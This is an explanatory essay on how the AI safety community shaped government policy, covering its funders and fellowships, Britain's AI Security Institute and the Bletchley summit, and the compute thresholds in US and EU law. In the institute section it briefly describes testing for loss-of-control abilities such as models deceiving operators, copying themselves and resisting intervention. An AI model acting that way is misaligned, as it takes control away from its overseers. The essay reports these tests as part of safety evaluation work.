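Online community-building supplies people to work on AI safety. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranks problems by their importance, their tractability and how few people work on them, and it runs a job board. In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed recalled that the site presented AI safety as neglected and that its listings later included the British government, OpenAI and Anthropic. A ministry that has to staff an AI team in a few months will find applicants in this community who know the literature and already believe the problem is urgent.

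Forecasts give officials probabilities and expected death tolls that they can compare with those for floods or influenza, whereas they can do little with the statement that AI might help terrorists. Luca Righetti of GovAI, a British research organisation on AI governance, produced such an estimate in December 2025. He supposed that AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them to plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which he equated to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty,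 which is the part a briefing is most likely to omit when it cites the number.

Ahmed said that the community also has its own polling organisations, which give journalists and policymakers figures on how many people fear AI. At one of his AI forums in Washington in 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer asked each participant for their probability of doom.

Research papers supply definitions and tests. Members often publish first on LessWrong, a web forum, or as preprints, because they think peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that three months at the frontier are "like three years in the rest of the world". Publishing quickly helps officials working to a deadline, who can adopt a proposed threshold or model-testing method while university researchers are still waiting for reviews.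 But officials who do this adopt it before many outsiders have looked for mistakes.

Prize competitions pay people to answer a question the sponsor has chosen. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Such a contest can attract critics who would never join the forum. It also gives officials a list of arguments to consult, and of people who can make them. But because entries must address the sponsor's question, the contest excludes the argument that biased hiring software is a more important problem.

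The study is better evidence of how the community works than of how much it has changed policy. It appeared in a special issue on the concentration of power in AI. The editors told Hendrix that contributors reviewed each other's papers, so critics of insular review were themselves partly relying on sympathetic reviewers. They had reason to, since several papers had met resistance at computer science conferences for discussing power at all. Ahmed said most of the people she had interviewed were earnest, and not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism.

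### Money and people

The largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, established by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its grants went to people building advanced AI as well as people warning about it. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and in 2019 it committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University in Washington. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, the organization has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

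Some of this money pays for staff in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy has funded, pays fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies, so the host offices get their expertise for free. Jacob Metcalf, an editor of the *First Monday* issue, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist organisations spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. He gave no source, so the figure is best treated as a critic's estimate.

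The numbers for GovAI are firmer because they come from GovAI itself. Markus Anderljung, the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, works there. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a record 74 people completed or took part in its three-month fellowship in 2025, with groups in both Washington and London for the first time. Its research staff grew from 11 to 17. Alumni of its programmes went to places including the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, but GovAI does not give the number who went to each. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, justifies the programmes by the shortage of expertise in government. Companies writing safety policies and officials writing public policy have increasingly asked its researchers for advice.

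Governments have since become large funders themselves, and by one account their money for AI safety "quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023". That claim is based on a table of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, which one person compiled from primary sources. The table includes about $764 million in itemised grants. The largest public sums are $159 million for the British institute, $74 million for ARIA, a British research agency, and $36.5 million from Canada.

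The method does not support such an exact claim. The table counts only itemised grants and leaves out donors' annual totals, which excludes much of the philanthropic funding. The itemised grants from all donors for 2020 and 2021 come to about $59 million, while the compiler's separate figure for Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety in 2021 alone is $81.7 million. For public funding, the table includes entire institutes and programmes. It also counts $20 million from the US National Science Foundation as government money, although Ahmed said the community's own philanthropies had brought about a pool of that size. The compiler also searched recent years more thoroughly than early ones. Governments clearly became major funders from 2023 onwards and may well have overtaken private donors since, but the date and size of any lead depend on which funding is counted.

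### Safety and ethics

Another group of researchers, usually working under the name of AI ethics, had been advising governments on AI for years. They studied wrongful arrests after mistaken face recognition, biased hiring software and the treatment of people who label data. Many of them argue that attention to hypothetical catastrophes takes money and political time away from harms that people already suffer. Some safety researchers reply that the ethicists' recommendations are too vague for engineers to implement.

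Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), tried to measure how separate the two groups are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and selected 6,442 on safety or ethics, using keyword lists and then a language model. They then mapped which researchers had written papers together. The map doesn't include citations, so two researchers who often cite each other would still appear unconnected if they never wrote together.

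Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one camp, either safety or ethics. Shared co-authors connected 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random. The division is real, but the 83.1 per cent figure overstates it. Roytburg and Miller classed 51 per cent of these authors as mixed because their papers matched both lists of keywords. The published percentages for the two camps add up to 83.1 only if one excludes every collaboration with a mixed author.

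Their claim that contact between the camps depends on a tiny elite is weaker still. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure is 52.9 per cent when labels are assigned at random, so most of this concentration would exist in any network of that shape. The data also exclude preprints and forum posts, where the community that Ahmed studied publishes much of its work, so that community could be more separate from ethics research than the conference papers suggest.

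Which group officials hear matters for policy. Roytburg and Miller argue that each camp gives policymakers an incomplete picture. They cite the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which they say largely neglects bias and fairness. That criticism is too harsh, because the report has a section on bias. Still, a government that recruits from only one of these networks will learn about only some of the risks, and may not realize that it has chosen one network's view over the other's.

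### Insularity and access

Critics say that a small and homogeneous network has gained far more access to governments than its numbers or evidence justify. Ties within the network can be very close. METR, which tests AI companies' models for dangerous capabilities, grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after working at OpenAI. Christiano is now head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer, which reported these connections, says the people it spoke to generally thought the participants were acting in good faith. But it warns that funders and researchers who share offices, friends and homes can mistake agreement for truth.

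Some insiders agree. After FTX collapsed, an essay on the effective altruists' own forum, *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, described the movement as "relatively homogenous, hierarchical, and insular". It also pointed out that people who claimed to foresee existential risks had failed to foresee their own benefactor's ruin. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) provides some evidence against the charge of groupthink. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition to the standard views than he and his colleagues had expected, although many did think that the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI. But the sample is small, and people who disagree about how a catastrophe would happen may still agree that it is the most important subject.

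Defenders of the community answer that policy normally works this way. Synthetic biologists sat on the committees that advised the British government about synthetic biology, and every established field has its fellowships and friendly officials. Ahmed partly agrees. She told Overthink that when people ask her whether the community distorts think tanks, polls and foundations, she answers that it uses them as their designers intended. She objects to the lack of disclosure. She and her colleagues found forum posts advising people not to mention that a project had links to effective altruism, and some professors took Future Fund money without looking into its purpose. Even if a network like this is normal, it should tell officials who is paying for the advice.

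A second defence is that industry spends more, which is true of lobbying and elections. Meta alone reported about $26 million of federal lobbying in the United States in 2025, on all subjects. In August of that year, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. But Coefficient Giving's $205 million is much more than Meta spent on lobbying over a similar period. The two sums are not directly comparable, because most of Coefficient Giving's money went to research and training rather than to persuading legislators. Although the community is weak in elections, it has a lot of expertise, which matters most when a subject is new and few officials understand it.

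Access also does not guarantee results. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy that made headlines for its support of innovation, but it also included a section on safeguarding against AI risks. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) treats that section as a sign of the community's political influence. However, the section shows only that the senators adopted the community's language or, at most, put its concerns on their agenda.

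The last defence is that many members have no financial stake in AI, unlike the executives whose warnings, critics say, advertise their products. This is largely correct for academics, forum writers and most staff of non-profit organisations, many of whom could earn several times as much at a company. It is less true of their funders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the second in 2022, the same year his Future Fund paid for research on the dangers of AI.

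## Britain: from extinction warnings to a state testing institute

Britain was the first country to turn the community's warnings into a public institution. It had DeepMind in London and Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Rishi Sunak, who became prime minister in October 2022, had many connections in Silicon Valley. Official British thinking about AI, however, had mostly avoided the subject of catastrophe. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes a House of Lords committee that discussed superintelligent machines in 2018 and decided that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The three wrote this history at GovAI, so it is partly an insider's account.

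The Lords committee also suggested that Britain host a global summit on AI ethics by the end of 2019. In 2021 Boris Johnson's government published a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower". British politicians had therefore wanted to lead the world's discussion of AI for several years before the extinction warnings reached Downing Street.

### March to June 2023

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (29 March 2023) left AI to existing regulators, who were to apply five general principles with no new legal force. Ministers wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. They thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, because rules might stifle innovation. Existential risk from AGI appears in a box about risk assessment, as an example of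 the "high impact but low probability" risks that a new central team would monitor. In the next paragraph of the box, the government explains that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. So officials already knew the argument about extinction and had decided that it called only for monitoring.

The government then announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April. It had first announced the body in March, in a review of foreign and security policy. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes an industrial policy project. The taskforce would build "sovereign" British capability, invest in infrastructure and public procurement, and start pilots in public services within six months. Ministers cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity. They also promised to make Britain a "global standard bearer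 for AI safety", mainly so that the public and businesses would trust the systems enough to use them.

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", according to their joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The executives agreed to work with the taskforce, whose main job was still to improve public services. Ritchie and his co-authors, relying on a journalist's later account, add that in the same month the three men argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

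Six days after the meeting, all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories.

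The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the suspicion that the warning was a marketing ploy. It is fair to ask this about the executives, because the one-sentence warning proposed no law or agency and committed them to nothing. The suspicion is less plausible for Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the risks.

In June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety, and on 18 June he put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth had warned publicly against a race to AGI and had signed that spring's open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* identifies safety research in preparation for the summit as the key task for the coming months. AI companies had promised the taskforce early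 or priority access to their models. Hogarth agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built such models.

The government had promised the £100 million five weeks before the extinction statement, for a purpose other than safety, so the statement cannot have prompted that commitment. Sunak and the three executives had also already written about existential risk, so the statement did not introduce the idea to Downing Street.

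But the taskforce's job did change between late April and mid-June. Warnings are the most likely reason, because the original aims of procurement and productivity did not call for a change. The meeting with the executives is a more likely cause than the public statement, since the executives could offer the government the access it needed to unreleased models. The vision behind the warnings probably redirected a budget that had been secured with a more optimistic one. It is unclear from the dates how much Sunak's own wish for an international role contributed.

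### A name for the dangerous part of AI

The redirected taskforce needed a subject narrower than AI in general, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) offered one in July. Seven of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and others came from universities and think tanks. The paper defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks and evading human control by deception.

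The definition depends on the word "could". Anderljung and his co-authors argued that nobody can reliably predict which model will turn out to be dangerous, so regulators should assume that any model more capable than its predecessors might be. They proposed that regulators could use the computing power used to train a model as a first filter. They did not think that the models then on the market had capabilities this dangerous, so the category they had defined, which was based on a future danger, might not yet have had any members.

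The definition also left out some existing dangers. One of the paper's own examples was a drug-discovery program that other researchers had set to search for poisons. It identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. The program fell outside the definition because it was a narrow system rather than a foundation model. Anderljung and his co-authors suggested more targeted rules for such systems and admitted that their definition was too imprecise for use in law.

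The concept suited a government with a pro-innovation policy. As Ritchie and his co-authors explain, the most capable models needed so much computing power that a government could limit its intervention to a handful of them and leave most AI companies alone. The definition also refers to "severe risks to public safety" without mentioning extinction, so officials could accept it without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Critics objected that regulating this way would centralise power and direct attention to speculative threats.

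The people who developed the concept had ways to reach the government. Jess Whittlestone, one of the main authors, worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, its response to the white paper's consultation, the think tank told the technology department that concern about "societal-scale risks" had grown since March. A minister told the UK Parliament that on 7 September the government had renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The summit kept the official name AI Safety Summit, but the minister's statement listed measures to "increase frontier AI safety" among the summit's aims.

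The term "frontier AI" has since become broader. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies it to AI agents, groups of agents and robots built on the most capable models, and deliberately sets no threshold of size or computing power. Governments can easily agree on a definition this flexible, but it gives a company little idea of whether a rule would apply to its product.

### The Bletchley summit

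A few days before the summit, Sunak said in a speech at the Royal Society that only the developers were testing frontier models and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how it could "write laws that make sense for something that we don't yet fully understand". He proposed instead that the state learn to test the models itself.

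The delegates met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Some Conservatives had opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without it would mean much less. China attended and signed the declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Governments and developers also agreed to work together on testing, and countries commissioned a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair.

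Before the summit, campaigners set out in *Taking control* (2023) what would make it merely "adequate". All participants would have to acknowledge that continued frontier development posed an extinction risk, agree in principle that major governments must limit further scaling of models, and accept that developers must prove very advanced systems safe before building or deploying them. The declaration did none of this. It was the first diplomatic text signed by both the United States and China to mention catastrophe from AI, but it left out the limits that the campaigners thought this risk required.

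### How the claim became a set of tests

Sunak's government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute during the summit. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), and quoted the mathematician I. J. Good on the value of sometimes taking science fiction seriously. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Donelan wanted it to move the discussion from the speculative and philosophical towards the scientific and empirical.

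A laboratory can't test whether AI will cause human extinction. The institute's founders therefore started from the claim, which they attributed to "some experts", that humanity could permanently lose control of advanced systems. They then asked what abilities a system would need for this to happen. It might deceive its operators, copy itself without help, adapt when people tried to intervene, or help build more powerful systems. Researchers can give a model tasks that require each of these abilities, then repeat them with the next model to see whether it does better.

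Loss of control was one of the institute's four areas of testing. The others were misuse, including cybercrime and help with biological or chemical weapons; the strength of a model's safeguards; and effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions. Security agencies were already familiar with weapons and hackers, so the list placed the AI safety community's least familiar fear, loss of control, among threats the state had long recognised. It also included some of the concerns of AI ethics.

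Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, described the work in November 2024. Oliver Ilott was the institute's director and Jade Leung its chief technology officer. Their staff had tested 16 models, using three main methods:

- **Automated benchmarks** put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick measure of its abilities.
- **Red-teaming** has specialists in a particular threat work with the model through detailed scenarios.
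- **Human uplift studies** resemble medical trials. Novices or computer science students attempt potentially harmful tasks with the help of AI, and researchers measure how much it improves their results.

The institute acknowledged from the start that these tests have limits. They may miss abilities that a model has, and they measure what it can do, not what it will do outside the test. A model that copies itself when a tester asks it to might never do so unprompted. The results can't confirm or refute the extinction statement, but they can show whether some of the abilities it presupposes are emerging. The institute doesn't certify models as safe, keeps some sensitive results secret and has no responsibility for release decisions.

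The tests nevertheless made the subject respectable in government. A year after Donelan had asked readers to take science fiction seriously, Ilott and Leung wrote that "AI safety isn't sci-fi". They counted ten countries or blocs that had equivalent institutes by then. Britain had also published its testing software for other governments and developers to use.

### Paris and the change of name

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. The hosts of the third, in Paris in February 2025, dropped safety from the title and called it the AI Action Summit. Even the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the final version of the study governments had commissioned at Bletchley, argued in its foreword that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". British ministers had made the same argument in April 2023. In Paris the American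 vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

On 14 February, three days after the summit ended, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new name dropped "safety", the community's own word, but the change hurt AI ethics researchers more than people worried about catastrophe. Bias, which had been in the founding paper, was no longer a focus, while work on the most dangerous capabilities continued. A government that wanted good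 relations with the Trump administration could present tests of those capabilities as national security more easily than tests for discrimination.

### Three years without a frontier AI law

Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" for warning of threats to the nation's way of life and then declining to legislate. The new government repeated its promise in the King's Speech but did not commit itself to a bill in that session. As technology secretary, Kyle said that ministers needed "a sense of humility" and should practise statecraft when dealing with companies that could outspend the British state on innovation. Ritchie and his co-authors suggest that the government feared losing investment, particularly from America.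 The government moved much faster on its plan for growth through AI. Before the institute was renamed, the government had announced that it would put it on a statutory footing. That would settle how the institute works with developers but would not necessarily restrict what they may build.

In 2026 the institute gained influence and money. In September Leung became its vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October the government promised the institute another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the new funding to recent events, including security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. Two days before the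 announcement, governments and companies took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

These shocks explain the new funding better than the warnings of 2023 do, although the institute already existed when ministers needed somewhere to send the money. The official justification had barely changed. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) again presents security as a condition of growth, on the grounds that it gives investors the confidence to build in Britain and encourages businesses to adopt AI.

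Legislation did not keep pace. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Muncaster (2026) wrote that the government's October programme included "tweaks to legislation" and new arrangements for responding to incidents. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. The institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China, but it relies on companies' goodwill for access, which gives it a reason to avoid antagonising them.

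On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which systems could improve themselves without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for an international agreement: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check developers' work; and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham planned to pursue a "Manchester Compact" along these lines during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, and to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He asked developers to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations. At the start of December, Britain still had no law imposing specific duties on frontier developers.

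In May 2023 three company heads had discussed existential threats with a prime minister whose government had almost no means of checking what they told him. In 2026 the warning also came from the state's own AI Security Institute (2026), which briefed Burnham on the growing risks in a letter dated 29 November. The companies still had access to him. He had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis the day before, and was due to speak to Sam Altman.

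### Who got what they wanted?

There is a good case that the British institute was a success for the vanguard. Hogarth and Leung held senior posts in the effort, the tests covered loss of control, and the government used a term the community had developed. Drexler lost control of nanotechnology once the state was paying for it, whereas people from the AI safety community helped decide how the government interpreted their warning. But they prevailed where the leading companies did not object. The companies had offered access to their models and endorsed cooperation with the taskforce. Binding rules were more likely to conflict with commercial interests, and on those the community has won a manifesto promise but no law.

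Sunak's "search for a global role", a phrase from the title of Ritchie and his co-authors' account of 2023, explains other parts of the story. A middle-sized country outside the European Union could not match American companies or the EU's market, but it could bring people together. That ambition explains the summit, the invitation to China and the reluctance to impose rules at home that might have driven companies away. It does not explain the choice of subject, since a summit on AI ethics, which the Lords had proposed, would also have given Britain a role. Nor does it explain why the institute survived Sunak's defeat. On balance, national ambition best explains why Britain acted in 2023, but the vanguard is the better explanation for what it built.

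A more sceptical view is that the government was performing for an audience at Bletchley Park, and that its talk of historic turning points committed it to nothing. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues develop the most serious version of this criticism in an article for the *Harvard Data Science Review*. Officials claimed in 2023 that humanity stood at a crossroads between immense public good and possibly irreparable harm. They then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and "light-touch national AI safety institutes", which Leslie and his co-authors consider far too weak for the problem the officials had described.

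They also argue that pre-deployment testing crowded out more basic questions, such as who decides which systems to develop and who benefits from them. They think AI should become a global public utility under democratic control.

The institute's argument for measuring first partly answers this. Its founding paper argued that governments needed to understand the technology better to make effective rules, and that companies' own tests had no common standard that outsiders could verify. Ilott and Leung wrote that their evaluations gave governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". This was a strong argument in 2023. Britain had few people able to test a frontier model, and a law written that summer would have relied on a definition that its own drafters considered too vague. The institute has also lasted too long, and done too much technical work, to be merely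 for show.

But Sunak's argument that the state knew too little to write rules becomes weaker with each year of measurement. By late 2026 the institute had been testing models for three years, and the prime minister was citing its advice when he warned of a tipping point, so he could no longer make that argument. Measuring first also did not settle who should decide. The institute can tell a minister that a new model has a dangerous capability, but the company still decides whether to release it.

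## The training-compute threshold in European and American law

The United States and the European Union, unlike Britain, wrote rules for the most capable models. They had to decide which models to examine before anyone had tested them, and both chose to use training compute, the total number of operations that computers perform while training a model. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. In October 2023, the United States set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Six weeks later, EU negotiators settled on 10^25.

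### From a trend to a number

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. If it had doubled every two years, the rate Moore's law gives for computer chips, it would have grown only sevenfold. OpenAI concluded that it was worth preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities".

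In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Ben Garfinkel, now GovAI's director, reports that Greg Brockman, the company's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. Garfinkel replied that the data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion, because progress that takes 300,000 times more computing is expensive and nobody can keep paying for it at that rate. Over a longer period, growth has been slower. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put it at about fourfold a year since 2010, doubling every six months.

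The case for regulating by compute is based on scaling laws and does not depend on AGI being near. Researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that as compute rises, a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls predictably. Models with a lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals.

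Compute also has practical advantages for a regulator. Heim and Koessler explain that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out computers can check the figure without seeing the model's design. More compute costs more money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and about $70 million for 10^26, excluding the cost of staff and earlier experiments.

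Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, credits GovAI with the suggestion to regulate capable models by compute. The specific number appeared in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose first author, Anderljung, worked at GovAI. The paper said that one simple approach would be to assume that any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example 10^26 FLOP", could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

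### Two legal forms

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, less than four months after that paper appeared. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls the order's threshold "the first living example of a compute threshold". The earlier paper or its authors are the most likely source of the number, because no government had regulated AI by training compute before. But officials who wanted a threshold above the models then on sale could have arrived at such a round number themselves.

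| | US Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act, Article 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^25 floating-point operations |
| Legal effect | The developer must report to the federal government | The law presumes "high-impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk; the developer may contest this |
| Duties | Report current and planned training, the protection of the model's weights against theft, and the results of safety tests | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its infrastructure |
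| Period | October 2023 to January 2025 | Duties apply from August 2025 |

The American order did not forbid anyone to train or release a model. It had the force of law for less than fifteen months before President Donald Trump took office and revoked it, which required only his signature. California used the order's 10^26 threshold again in a 2025 statute, SB 53.

The EU's compute threshold is part of a regulation that only the EU's legislature can repeal. The Commission can change the threshold as technology changes, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users.

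Engineers usually estimate the compute behind a language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words that the model learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct the error. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

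6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Llama's training compute was nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, Llama's training would have occupied about 200,000 such chips for a week. In practice it would take more, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

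The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European threshold of 10^25, but at fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs pass from one to the other in about twenty months.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act contained no training-compute threshold because it regulated what people used AI for. It banned a few uses and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, which the Commission expected to make up 5 to 15 per cent of all applications. A company that supplied a model to others only had to cooperate with them. The Mozilla Foundation pointed out that a system designed without a specific use would automatically fall outside the high-risk category, so the draft effectively exempted developers of general-purpose models from several requirements.

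The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, set out to close this gap. It opened a Brussels office with a team of three in mid-2021, according to NEWS.am, and published the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) that August. The first change went against the institute. In November, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, added an article that explicitly excluded general-purpose systems. A contributor to the effective altruists' forum argued in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* that the article would let companies avoid checks on the systems that needed them most, but also gave legislators a place to add requirements for those systems alone.

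In March 2022 the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told a European Parliament hearing that general-purpose systems should meet the AI Act's standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Jones, 2022, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*). In May France, which had taken over the presidency of the EU Council, proposed that the Act cover these systems. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported the proposal under the headline "France backs major FLI position".

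An organisation's newsletter is poor evidence of that organisation's influence, though the order of events fits. The institute also said little about catastrophe in its arguments. The Future of Life Institute (2022) warned that a single flaw in a general-purpose system could spread to many products, and cited a system that researchers had found to be biased against Muslims. It argued that small European companies would discover such faults only when they experimented with the system. These arguments suited a law about product safety and fundamental rights.

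The largest developers resisted EU rules for general-purpose AI. Microsoft told the Czech government, the next to chair the Council, that it saw "no need" for a section on such systems, PYMNTS reported. Large technology companies wanted the duties to fall on "downstream deployers", the businesses that build products on their models, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the details for later. Developers could have avoided those duties by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms of service.

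OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier. Parliament was working more slowly, so it had time to react, and in June 2023 it voted to impose duties on foundation models themselves, regardless of their use. By then well-known scholars of AI ethics, including Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna, had also called on the EU to regulate general-purpose AI across its whole life cycle, and 57 people and organisations had signed in support. The safety and ethics camps both wanted this extension of the law, so neither can take sole credit for it, and the release of ChatGPT probably influenced legislators more than either camp did.

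The talks between Parliament and the governments nearly failed that autumn. At a technical meeting on 9 November 2023, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), governments objected to any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out two hours early. France, Germany and Italy then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted by Verfassungsblog (2023). Developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, but the binding rules would cover only products such as ChatGPT, not the models behind them, such as GPT-4.

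Fortune (2023) attributed the three governments' position to the interests of their own companies. Germany was backing Aleph Alpha, in which SAP and Bosch had invested. In France, Cédric O, a former digital minister who had helped found Mistral, was leading the company's lobbying. France's reversal supports this explanation. In May 2022, when the leading general-purpose systems were American, France proposed covering them. After Mistral was founded in 2023, France had a company of its own to protect, and it opposed rules for the underlying models.

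Spain, which by then held the Council presidency, drafted the compromise. Its text of 28 November, published as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), divided general-purpose models into an ordinary tier and a tier with "systemic risk". It presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the American order, and that it had a significant effect on the market once it had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The compute test came from outside the EU, while the user test resembled the EU's own law on online platforms, which imposes extra duties on services with 45 million users.

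The Bletchley Declaration's definition of frontier AI was also on its way into a binding law. The Spanish text defined high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general purpose AI models", almost the same words the declaration had used four weeks earlier.

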